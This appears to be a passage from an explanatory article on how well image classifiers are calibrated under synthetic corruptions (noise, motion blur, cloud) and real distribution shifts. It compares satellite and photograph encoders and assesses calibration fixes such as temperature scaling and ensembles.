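| Sensor noise | Satellite images | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise | Photographs | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Motion blur | Photographs | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Cloud | Satellite images | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
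| Cloud | Photographs | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Noise produces a higher ECE than motion blur in both groups at every severity, and even severity-2 noise does more harm than severity-5 blur. Almost every encoder became overconfident. In a separate test on five pixel-labelling data sets, the strongest noise multiplied the satellite encoders' ECE by 8.3 on average, and the strongest blur multiplied it by 4.8. For the photograph encoders, the factors were 7.3 and 3.5.

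However, the noise was also much stronger than the blur. The next table averages over all 16 encoders. As with ResNet-50 earlier, accuracy plus ECE is an upper bound on average confidence. The true value should be close to this bound, because nearly all the calibration errors are overconfidence.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
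| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The encoders' confidence is about the same under severity-3 noise as under the strongest blur, but their accuracy is 15 per cent on the noisy images and 47 per cent on the blurred ones. Increasing the noise further brings accuracy close to chance without changing confidence.

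Severity-3 noise and severity-5 cloud both reduce accuracy to 0.15, but the ECE is 0.59 under noise and 0.50 under cloud. At that accuracy, noise causes more overconfidence than hiding the ground with cloud does. The table doesn't allow a comparison of noise and blur at equal accuracy, because accuracy under blur never falls below 0.47.

The effect of mild noise also depends on the data. On the two sets of ordinary colour images, the satellite encoders had an ECE of 0.03 under severity-1 noise, slightly below the 0.05 under severity-1 blur. The average of 0.29 in the first table therefore comes almost entirely from the other two sets, which include satellite bands outside visible light. Lehmann and colleagues set the noise separately for each type of sensor, and they warn that the same severity level does not mean the same physical strength on every data set.

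### Encoders that barely react to damage

The satellite encoders were more overconfident than the photograph encoders under every corruption and severity, although the two groups were equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images. To look for a reason, Lehmann and colleagues compared the encoders' outputs for clean and corrupted images, using a similarity score that is 1 when the outputs keep the same arrangement relative to one another. The satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the photograph encoders 0.61. If an encoder's output hardly changes when an image is corrupted, the classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much.

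The evidence for this explanation is correlational and was weakest under noise, where none of the five severities gave a statistically significant result. The encoder Panopticon had a rigid output but was still the least overconfident by one of Lehmann and colleagues' measures. Differences in training may also matter. Lehmann and colleagues point out that training on photographs often includes blurred and recoloured copies, while many satellite encoders are trained mainly on cropped, flipped and partly hidden images. Training on blurred images could also explain part of the photograph encoders' low ECE under motion blur.

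None of the usual fixes solved the problem under cloud, the corruption the paper reports in detail. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, left the satellite group's ECE at severity 3 almost unchanged (0.400 before and 0.403 after). Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat, but all five used the same frozen encoder, which limited how much their predictions could differ on a damaged image. A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many possible decision rules, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

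Rejecting doubtful answers didn't work either. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10 per cent of answers raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruptions got stronger, and under noise it became slightly negative for three of the satellite encoders.

The ranking of encoders by ECE on clean images was also almost unrelated to their ranking under severity-3 cloud (Kendall's tau = 0.07). The best-calibrated encoder depended on the corruption. At severity 3, Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE under noise (0.25) and cloud (0.09), while ViT-L/16 had the lowest under blur (0.04) but an ECE of 0.43 under noise.

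### New hospitals, scanners and places

The noise in the satellite study is more realistic than in ImageNet-C, but it is still synthetic. Roschewitz and colleagues added no synthetic corruption. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from a different source. The changes included different mammography and X-ray machines, tissue staining methods and wildlife camera locations, as well as drawings instead of photographs.

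Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from a foundation model were better calibrated on the new sources than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction method was then applied. A further test indicated that this was due to the pretraining, not the size of the models. This doesn't contradict the satellite results, because Lehmann and colleagues compared two kinds of pretrained encoder with each other and kept both frozen.

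Ensembles of three networks were also better calibrated than single ones. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best on the new sources, but scaling the average gave better calibration on the familiar source.

Energy-based calibration and density-aware calibration were both designed for changed data. The first computes a temperature for each image from the overall size of its scores. The second uses the distance, measured inside the network, between an image and known examples. Together, they had previously given the best published results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

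Energy-based calibration is fitted partly on images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures, which gives it an advantage that earlier comparisons ignored. Roschewitz and colleagues added the same images to the fitting data for ordinary temperature scaling, with their target probability spread evenly over all the labels. Temperature scaling then did at least as well as energy-based calibration, and once every method had the extra images, the methods did not differ significantly. Density-aware calibration helped a great deal on mammograms, made some results worse on tissue samples and changed little on several other tasks.

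The texture images probably help by raising the fitted temperature. A network can only give nearly even probabilities on a texture if its confidence is lower on all images, and lower confidence is appropriate for images on which it makes more mistakes. This would also explain why the extra images made calibration worse on the familiar source in several tasks. For ensembles, which already tend to be less confident, the extra images often made calibration worse on the new sources too.

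Training can have a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct label slightly below 1, with a penalty on very confident predictions. Without later correction, this combination gave the lowest ECE on the new sources in seven of the eight tasks. After a correction step, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

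### What a ranking on corrupted images is worth

Some conclusions from corrupted test sets carry over to real changes. Ensembles were the best calibrated under strong corruption in the 2019 comparison, and they still help when the images come from a new hospital. Finer rankings are much less reliable. The order of networks changes when a disc-shaped blur is replaced by a comet-shaped one of the same size, and the best correction method on ImageNet-C lost most of its lead on natural changes once its rivals had the same extra data. A paper that tests only on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C can show that a method handles those simulated corruptions at the strengths tested. Claiming better calibration in use also requires images from a different real source and the same fitting data for every method compared.

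Natural changes can't replace simulated ones for comparing blur with noise. A new X-ray machine may alter sharpness, noise, contrast and the mix of patients at once, so we can't tell which of them caused a rise in ECE. A more direct test would photograph the same scenes with one camera, changing only the focus in one series and only the amount of light in another, and compare the network's confidence at focus and light settings that give equal accuracy.
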